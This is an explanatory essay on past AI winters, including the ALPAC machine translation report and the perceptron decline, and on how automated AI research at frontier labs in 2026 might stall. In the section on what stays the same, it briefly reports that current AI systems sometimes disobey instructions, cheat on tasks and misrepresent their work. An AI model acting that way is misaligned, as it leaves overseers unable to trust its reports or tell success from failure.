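# What past boom and bust cycles in AI research imply for stalls in automated research

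## AI winters, automated research and the ways research can stall

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for, and interest in, artificial intelligence after a period of high expectations. The phrase dates from 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the subject at its annual meeting. Researchers who had lived through the lean years of the 1970s warned the business world that enthusiasm had become excessive. They described a chain reaction, modeled on a nuclear winter, in which pessimism spreads among researchers and then in the press, funders make deep cuts, and serious research eventually stops. Three years later, the market for specialized AI computers collapsed. Standard histories count two major winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 2000, plus several smaller episodes, although the historian Thomas Haigh denies that the 1970s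 were a winter.

In nearly all of those episodes, people came up with the ideas, wrote and ran the programs, and judged the results, and they needed salaries while they did it. By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and run a growing share of the experiments. The old explanations of why AI research slows down therefore need re-examining, because only some of the shortages they describe are of work that AI systems now do.

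### Money, attention and progress

Writers use "winter" for several different declines. TechTarget's *AI winter*, a reference article for business technology buyers, defines winters as dormant periods when customers' interest declines. ICAEW's *The history of AI winters*, from a professional body for accountants, is about research budgets. In its account, the projects of the early decades fell far short of their designers' proposals, several countries and funding agencies commissioned reports that turned out to be gloomy, and funders around the world slashed research money. Neither account measures how fast researchers were making discoveries.

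A stall is a long slowdown or halt in research progress, with or without a fall in funding. Research can continue with very little money, as theoretical work on neural networks did through the 1970s. A field can also get more money and more people every year and only just keep its pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples of fields where the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labor. Economists call this diminishing returns. Public attention is a poor guide to either funding or progress, since newspapers can lose interest in a technology while its developers are doing well.

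It matters whether research has stalled or lost its funding, because adding researchers, human or AI, might end a stall but would not reverse a legislature's budget cut.

### The usual suspects

Accounts of past winters usually offer four causes:

- Hardware limits: the methods need more computing power than anyone can get at the time.
- Overpromising: researchers or companies make public claims about what AI will do, and when, that the methods of the time cannot meet.
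- Funding shocks: money suddenly disappears for reasons at least partly outside the research, such as a new law or a market crash.
- Exhausted paradigms: a shared approach to building AI, such as hand-written rules or trained neural networks, stops yielding much however hard people work at it.

The causes overlap. In the ICAEW account, funding cuts follow broken promises, but those promises often broke because the hardware was too weak or the paradigm had little left to offer. A field may lose a few years when a method reaches its limits after modest claims, but it can lose its funding if researchers had promised much more.

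### How much of AI research AI systems now do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analyzing the results. Strictly defined, automated research is AI research in which AI systems do most of the work of proposing, coding, running and judging experiments. Many people use the term more loosely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research. The leading companies already met that looser standard when the workshop took place in July 2025. They have partly met the strict one, with progress varying by stage.

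Coding is the part of AI research where automation is furthest along. Chan, Winter and their co-authors, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that the AI share of approved code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. That figure counts only lines that engineers merged into the production codebase. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

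AI systems are also very good at running experiments toward a goal that somebody else has set. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between model and human is more informative than the speedup alone.

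Chan and colleagues give a lower and faster-moving number for research work as a whole. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this share among its indicators, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and where computing power goes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may yield much more or much less than a person's eight hours.

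The newest evidence concerns results and comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted before publication. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings: Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from other companies, but none of these figures indicates a slowdown.

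The reported gains are smaller for measures closer to actual progress in AI. Code per engineer went up eightfold. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI (the company thinks the truth was somewhat lower). The models themselves are getting better about twice as fast. These figures have different dates and baselines, so they shouldn't be divided by one another, but the pattern fits Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project gets only about 1.8 times faster. At Anthropic, code review has already become a bottleneck because engineers receive more code than they can comfortably review.

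The work people still do is mostly choosing and judging. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Agents also need steering as they work. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic found that in coding sessions generally, users make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

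Models may be improving at research judgment as they did at coding, only later. Anthropic identified 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their proposals with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had done badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

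In April 2026, Anthropic made the most complete attempt so far to hand a whole research project to AI. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size production models.

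### What changes when the researchers are AI systems

Good human researchers are scarce and slow to train. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought guesses that the number of top people behind the biggest innovations in AI may be only in the double digits, and the article mentions reports of $100 million signing bonuses at Meta. A trained AI system is a file that can be copied, so a company with one good AI researcher can run as many copies as it has chips for, day and night. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers such companies employ now.

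A company can also shut down its automated researchers after a funding cut and restart them later with their skills intact, provided that the company survives or someone buys the model files. When human researchers lose funding, they take other jobs, students choose other subjects, and the field loses much of its unwritten know-how, so it may need years to recover even after the money returns.

The chips that AI researchers run on, however, can be reassigned. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model to more secure environments, and within a week the computing power assigned to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models, so it stayed in research. In a year when the company badly needed revenue, it might have used the chips to serve paying customers instead, leaving the AI researchers that ran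 on them as idle as if they had been laid off.

This follows because AI labor runs on computing power. At mid-August list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing power a day on agents, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, although the company's own costs are presumably lower than what it charges customers. The labor can still be cheap per hour. The $18,000 supervision project cost $22.50 for each hour that an agent ran. But experiments and the AI systems that work as researchers draw on the same pool of computing power, called research compute. A shortage therefore reduces an automated laboratory's thinking time as well as its experiments, whereas human researchers can still think when they run short of computers.

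### What stays the same

Experiments need chips, electricity and funding, whether people or AI systems design them. Some also take a long time. A large training run can last three months or more, and adding a million researchers does not shorten one that is already under way.

It also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, which the weaknesses of AI systems can make harder. Chan, Winter and their co-authors report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete. Producing more results is an advantage when a trustworthy score can separate the good from the bad, as in the supervision project, but otherwise it just means more to check. Even a sound score can mislead, as that project's trouble with production-scale models suggests.

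Anthropic has described three ways the present trend could stall. Returns to scale might diminish until only a new idea, such as a replacement for the architecture behind all current leading models, could get research moving again. The supply of chips, power or network capacity might set the limit. An outside shock might also disrupt the supply of computing power or electricity and make investment more expensive. These scenarios cover exhausted paradigms, hardware limits and something close to a funding shock, but not overpromising, the other usual cause. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet leveled off, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Toner and colleagues, whose workshop predates all of the 2026 figures, found no consensus among their experts on whether progress was more likely to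 accelerate or plateau. They warned that new data might not settle the question because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### What to ask of a past stall

The useful question for each historical case is which input ran short and whether automated researchers would have supplied it. Answering it means imagining the laboratory of the time with unlimited capable research labor but the same computers, data and budget. If the laboratory lacked people to write and test programs, automated researchers would have filled the gap. If its computers were a thousand times too slow, they mostly would not have helped, except by writing more efficient software. If a government stopped paying, cheap labor would have made the remaining money go further but would not have restored the funding. The hard case is when ideas ran out, because the answer depends on whether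 more searching would have found the next paradigm and, where AI research also improves the automated researchers, on how quickly they get better at searching.

Cases examined in this way can show how a stall comes about, but not how likely another one is. Two major winters in the seventy years since 1956 are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if winters occurred at random and at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about one a decade to about one every three centuries. There is also little reason to think the rate has stayed constant while the funders, the hardware and now the researchers have changed. The cases are not independent, since some of the same agencies and people appear in several of them. They are also famous because something went wrong, which leaves out every boom that ended quietly.

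## Machine translation and the ALPAC report of 1966

Machine translation lost most of its American funding in the 1960s, before either of the two major AI winters. US agencies had begun paying for it in the mid-1950s because they wanted to read Soviet science and believed they had too few people who knew Russian. In 1966 a committee requested by the same agencies concluded that the machines did not work and that there was no shortage. The committee published costs, test scores and grant lists in unusual detail, so it is fairly easy to see what had run short.

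### Six rules and 250 words

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists and government officials. Leon Dostert, a Georgetown University language scholar who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials, led the project jointly with IBM. The operator, who knew no Russian, punched the sentences onto cards, and the computer took six or seven seconds to translate each one.

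The program had a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems and endings) and six rules. Numerical tags on the dictionary entries made the computer check neighboring words. For instance, the Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its tag made the computer check the previous word, and if that was *nauka* ("science"), a second tag selected "of". Other rules swapped two words, omitted a word or added one.

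*The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by the historian Hutchins, shows how little the demonstration covered. The program never checked beyond adjacent words, no Russian word had more than two English translations, and the sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. The program could have translated more chemistry sentences built on the same few patterns. But it could translate the sentences about politics and military life, which the newspapers liked best, only because the linguists had written dictionary entries for those particular sentences.

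In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert compared the event to the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk and warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. Alongside these caveats, he predicted that computers might be translating "important functional areas of several languages" within five years, perhaps three, and that translating scientific and technical writing in general might take as many as 100 rules. The story made the front page of the *New York Times*.

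The demonstration succeeded in attracting money. The CIA, through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown some $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. Georgetown's new team studied the demonstration's coding scheme for a few months, then abandoned it. Other groups started in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that world spending on machine translation had grown from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958, half of it American.

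### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel took up the field's first research post, at MIT, in 1951. Before the demonstration, Bar-Hillel (1953) had called fully automatic, highly accurate translation out of the question in the near future. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), a survey for the US Office of Naval Research, Bar-Hillel called the aim unreasonable, so at least one sponsor had a written warning seven years before the committee reported.

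The best-known version of the argument is in Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In its example, a small boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Any reader picks the enclosure at once, knowing that toy boxes are larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, but no dictionary or grammar of the time contained that fact.

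Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched much of the research, had suggested that a computer could determine a word's meaning by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. Nearby words can even mislead. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that chooses a meaning by association will choose the same meaning of "pen" for both and get one of them wrong.

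Colleagues usually replied that someone could simply give the machine the knowledge it lacked. Bar-Hillel thought this hopeless because it would require a universal encyclopedia and much more. People who know that a room contains eight chairs also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. They infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same.

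Bar-Hillel also explained that capable researchers had been so hopeful because they had solved the easy problems first and expected their early pace to continue. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English translations. A program that cut these to about eighty would seem to have done most of the job, but the remaining choices were the hard ones and would take many times the effort already spent.

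Bar-Hillel correctly identified the knowledge that programs lacked, but he was wrong to say that no imaginable program could supply it. Today's language models pick up such knowledge from enormous quantities of text and handle the sentence easily. This later success could not help a sponsor in 1960, however, and the field came to accept his diagnosis. Victor Yngve, who headed MIT's translation project, wrote in 1964 that the work had hit a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to understand what they translated. Josselson (1971), who was still running a translation project at Wayne State University, reported general agreement that fully automatic, high-quality translation was exceedingly difficult, if not impossible.

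### What ALPAC measured

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

ALPAC first checked whether anyone needed more translation. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Federal agencies spent roughly $13 million a year on translation of all kinds. The committee could not see why the agencies should spend substantial sums to mechanize an industry of fewer than 5,000 people, many of them short of work.

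The report then compared machines with people on cost and speed. The Air Force's machine translation service in Ohio processed about 100,000 Russian words a day and employed editors to correct the output. Its translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overhead and equipment. The Air Force's own translators cost $40, outside contractors $33, and the Joint Publications Research Service about $22. The machine service took 109 days to process an average document. Contractors needed about 75 days for a document of typical length, and the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. A faster computer would have saved little, because editing and page layout made up over 70% of the machine service's costs.

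John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, had 36 people rate sentences from six translations of one Russian book. Three of the translations were by people and three by machines, and he didn't tell the raters which was which. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, raters who knew no Russian gave the human translations averages of 7.4 to 8.3 and the machine translations 4.7 to 5.7. A 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study. In a separate test on physics documents, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Editing the machine output narrowed the gaps to 11% and 13%.

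Raw output was cheap, at $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, so ALPAC asked whether the saving could make up for the readers' lost time. It calculated the net saving S per 1,000 words as:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Here C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay including benefits, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader spends on the machine and human versions. ALPAC put human translation at $21.60, pay at $10 an hour, and reading time at 0.16 hours for the machine version and 0.08 for the human one. Each reader of the machine version therefore loses 80 cents' worth of time. With 18 or more readers, the lost time is worth more than the $13.97 saved on the translation, and one agency routinely distributed 175 copies.

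The doubled reading time came from Carroll's raters and may overstate the slowdown. If readers are only 21% slower, as in the physics test, the break-even point rises to between 65 and 85 readers. That is still far below 175, so the conclusion holds for widely distributed documents either way.

### The advice and the money

ALPAC counted $19.8 million of government support for machine translation research up to 1965: $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million directly from the CIA. Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that the true figure for American translation research was nearer $12–13 million, because much of the Air Force's money probably went to computer equipment and some grants had little to do with translation.

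The committee recommended funding two areas. The first was practical work on translation, including ways to evaluate it, speed up human translators and compare machine aids. The second was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which the committee wanted the government to support as a science, whether or not it had any foreseeable use in translation. Before publication, some reviewers feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop funding this research too, so Pierce added an estimate that four or five centers could make good use of $2.5–3 million a year. By ALPAC's count, the government had been spending an average of about $2 million a year, so the committee was proposing to spend more money on a different goal.

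The ALPAC committee judged machine translation by short-term savings, and critics usually complain that this was the wrong standard for a young field. But the committee had considered two grounds for support, challenging research relevant to an agency's mission and an early practical payoff, and found that the agencies had funded much of the work in the hope of an early payoff. Hutchins objects, more convincingly, that the committee considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian and ignored commerce and other languages. Hutchins also objects that it compared the polished sentences of 1954 with recent output from ordinary scientific text and remarked that the older ones were more readable, although the 1954 team had designed its program to translate those particular sentences.

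Funding had begun to fall before the report came out. Air Force support dropped from about $2 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. After the report, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. Wayne State's project lasted until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. Hutchins estimates that the US government provided no substantial funding for about twenty years, while research continued in Europe and Japan. Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), argues that the field was so vulnerable to cuts because it depended on a handful of sponsors.

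### Tests that sponsors could trust

ALPAC had also complained that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality. Carroll's experiment showed that people could measure it reliably, but grading six translations took more than 160 hours of trained raters' time. Carroll concluded that the field still needed a method that was easy as well as reliable.

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, resumed funding speech recognition in the mid-1980s under new conditions. Its program manager, Charles Wayne, had competing teams work on the same task with the same training recordings, then tested their systems on recordings that were not in the training set. The National Bureau of Standards, which had no system of its own in the contest, ran the scoring. A computer compared each transcript with the correct one and counted the errors.

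Other areas of language research, such as searching documents and extracting facts from news reports, soon adopted shared tests. Translation was harder to score automatically because a sentence has many correct translations. The agency's evaluations in the early 1990s still relied on human judges. In 2002 IBM researchers introduced BLEU, which scores a machine's output by how many of its short word sequences also appear in human translations.

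In 1954 the developers had picked the sentences, written the dictionary to fit them and announced the result. Under the new arrangement, somebody else chose the test material and did the scoring. A sponsor could see the error rate fall from year to year and keep funding systems that were still poor, without relying on forecasts of when they would be good. Researchers could also check every small change to a program at almost no cost.

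Shared tests were only one reason for the recovery. Computers had become much faster, and statistical methods that learned from examples were replacing hand-written rules. Hutchins also mentions a 1992 American report on Japan's progress in machine translation. But the tests helped the statistical methods win support, because scorers counted errors regardless of whether a system followed an accepted theory of language.

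### A weak method and the wrong promise

By 1966 rule-based translation had failed. Rules about words and their neighbors could not supply the knowledge needed to translate Bar-Hillel's example. With unlimited labor, researchers would have produced larger dictionaries and more rules, and perhaps discovered sooner that these were not enough. The methods that eventually worked needed far more digital text and computing power than anyone had in the 1960s.

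A separate failure was that researchers had led their sponsors to expect translation without human help. The Air Force's service failed by that standard because it needed editors, even though its costs were in the same range as those of human translation. More modest uses of computers were already proving useful. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In the agency's trials, translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors. Bar-Hillel had urged the field to settle for this general kind of partnership between people and machines, and sponsors who had paid for one would have had less reason to feel cheated. They could also have tested the promise of unaided translation in 1954, because Carroll's experiment needed only raters, stopwatches and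 some sentences that the developers had not chosen, all of which were available then.

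## Neural networks from 1958 to 2012: a method abandoned before the hardware existed

Machine translation before 1966 relied on rules that linguists wrote by hand. In the same years, other researchers wanted machines to learn rules from examples, and they built the first artificial neural networks, the ancestors of today's leading AI models. Most of them left the field in the mid-1960s. Interest returned in the late 1980s, faded in the 1990s, and came back for good after 2012. The central idea, a network of simple units with adjustable connections, stayed much the same.

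### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, showed reporters in Washington a computer simulation of a machine called the perceptron. The computer received pictures of squares placed at random on the left or right of a field and named the correct side 97 times out of 100. Rosenblatt said it had needed only thirty to forty examples to learn the difference.

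The *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt said that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and that after one more difficult step they would translate speech instantly. These promises went further than Dostert's in 1954 and had fewer caveats. Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

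A perceptron is built from threshold units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. The Mark I, the physical machine that Rosenblatt's team built, had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Fixed wiring connected the sensors to 512 intermediate units, each of which received signals from at most 40 sensors. Adjustable weights connected the intermediate units to eight output units.

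Training changed the weights only after a mistake. If an output was 0 when it should have been 1, training slightly raised the weights on the active inputs, and in the opposite case it lowered them. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights could perform the task, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. What a perceptron could learn therefore depended on which tasks it could perform with some setting of its weights.

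*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) points out that the 1958 demonstration used an easy task. The perceptron compared pictures by how much they overlapped and ignored their shape, so it could not have told triangles from squares of about the same size if both had appeared at random positions. Rosenblatt knew this, and his 1962 book listed fifteen open problems. He thought that separating a figure from its background was among the most baffling.

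### What one layer cannot do

The standard example of a job that defeats a single threshold unit is the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The unit would have to satisfy four conditions at once:

- Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
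- Inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is zero or more, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights and threshold can meet all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. The hidden unit adds the two inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5, which happens only when both are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's output, and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) the result is 1, so the output is 1. For (0, 0) the result is 0, and for (1, 1) it is 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0 both times.

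Researchers understood this years before the book that made the problem famous. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of one-layer networks and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the extra layers.

### What the 1969 book proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They studied machines like Rosenblatt's, with one layer of adjustable weights, and asked how many sensors each intermediate unit must be connected to. A perceptron is interesting only if each unit examines a small part of the picture, because a unit that could examine the whole picture could do the entire job by itself.

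Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity (whether the number of dark points is odd or even), which extends XOR to a whole picture, requires at least one intermediate unit connected to every sensor. For connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece), the number of connections required per unit grows with the picture, reaching many hundreds on a 100-by-100 grid.

One of their connectedness proofs comes down to the same contradiction as XOR. Each intermediate unit is assumed to cover only a small circle. The figure in the proof is long and in two pieces. Altering either end alone makes it a single piece, but altering both leaves it in two. No unit covers both ends, so the total reaching the output unit is a sum of separate contributions from the left, the middle and the right. That total must be above the threshold for the two connected figures and no higher than the threshold for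 the two disconnected ones. This is impossible, because the two connected totals add up to the same amount as the two disconnected totals.

Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program could test for connectedness using very little memory. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and readers could hardly tell by eye which of the two patterns on the book's cover was connected.

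The book's theorems still hold, but it proved almost nothing about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. It offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which turned out to be wrong. It also called the question an important research problem and said that someone might yet find a powerful learning theorem.

### Why the first groups gave up

Histories of AI often say that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* played a large part in the decline of neural network research. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022), for example, says that the book contributed to worldwide cuts in funding for neural networks. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) disputes the "official" view that Minsky and Papert had shown that researchers had to abandon the whole approach. Olazaran argues that this view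 won because symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, was establishing itself as the legitimate form of AI.

The dates support this view. Besides Rosenblatt's group, the thesis covers two American projects, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute. Both had largely stopped by about 1966, three years before the book appeared. Minsky had been making similar arguments since around 1960, in print and in public quarrels with Rosenblatt, so his criticism could have done damage before the book was published. But Widrow told Olazaran that the book's results were irrelevant to his group, which was already working on more complicated networks.

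Widrow said he left because he lacked a training method. His group could train a network whose second layer was fixed, and it had some success with a tiny network in which both layers were adjustable, but it never found a general rule. Rosen's group also failed to find one, and Rosenblatt listed the problem as unsolved. Widrow's group also had more promising work in other areas. Its rule for training a single unit worked very well in antennas that suppress jamming, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to improve telephone lines.

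Researchers also competed for funds. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines without seeming to get anywhere. Papert's *One AI or Many?*, on Daily Papert, compares the standard history to a fairy tale in which he has a role, but he also admitted that hostility, and a belief that neural networks were wasting research money, had helped drive the work. The Office of Naval Research could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time. ARPA (now DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it had chosen symbolic AI. When Rosen's group switched to robotics, it needed up to two years to win ARPA's support, partly because some of the people it had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

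Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the naval office, blamed the technology of the time. Rosenblatt never got the money for the large machines he wanted, but Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless because "the means of implementation were not there".

Of these explanations, the missing training method best fits what the researchers did. Three groups ran into the obstacle, and two of them switched to work that was going better. More money might have kept them trying longer. Slow computers ruled out useful networks, but they did not prevent anyone from finding the method, because the XOR network described above has only five weights and two thresholds. With unlimited labor, researchers might well have found the method in the 1960s, but they would have had no machine big enough to show how useful it was.

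When Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, he was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak.

### Backpropagation and the second decline

The missing method reached a wide audience in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on "back-propagating errors" in *Nature*. Paul Werbos had described essentially the same calculation in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but few people noticed.

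The difficulty had been working out which weights contributed to a wrong answer. Threshold units make this hard because their output jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly, so a small change to any weight slightly changes the error. The network computes its answer to an example, layer by layer, and compares it with the correct one. The algorithm then works backward from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how the error depends on each layer from the result for the layer after it. It moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with another example.

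Nothing guarantees that this method will find the best weights. Hawkins, Minsky and Papert had all written as if progress would require something like the perceptron's learning theorem, but the method worked well enough without one.

Its first well-known success was reading handwritten digits. Bell Laboratories began the work in the mid-1980s with examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 its networks were reading checks in commercial machines. Digits suited the computers of the time because there are only ten of them, while larger problems needed far more examples and computing power. During the 1990s many researchers moved to rival techniques, such as support vector machines, which had firmer mathematical foundations and did well on small datasets. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s, despite a flurry of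 interest in the mid-1990s.

### Two graphics cards

From 2010, research teams competed each year to label photographs from ImageNet, a huge collection of internet pictures that paid online workers had sorted into categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network with eight layers of adjustable weights, now known as AlexNet. They trained it with backpropagation on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

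The team trained AlexNet in five or six days on two graphics cards built for video games. A game must repeat the same arithmetic for millions of pixels many times a second, so a graphics processor contains hundreds of small units that calculate in parallel. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple multiplications and additions, repeated for many weights, so the same chips suited it.

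### Thirty years at one MIPS

The roboticist Hans Moravec makes the strongest case that weak hardware held AI back. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he writes that general computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second).

Until about 1990, AI laboratories used improvements in hardware to buy cheaper computers, and more of them, rather than faster ones. In the 1960s, a computer that ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) cost a few million dollars. By the early 1980s, 1 MIPS cost about $100,000, by the middle of the decade $10,000, and by 1990 $1,000. Researchers' machines then started getting faster, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Money was the main reason for the delay, but attitudes contributed.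 Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, his adviser and a founder of the field, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At one operation per instruction, that would have taken about 16,000 years on a 1-MIPS computer and about 30 years on a 500-MIPS computer of 1998. A researcher in 1990 could therefore have written the program correctly but been unable to finish training the network.

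Chess programs had regular access to the fastest computers because companies liked the publicity, and the programs improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to beating the world champion in 1997. Speech recognition followed a similar pattern. By 1984 IBM could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, according to Haigh, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. About a decade later, the same general approach ran on home computers.

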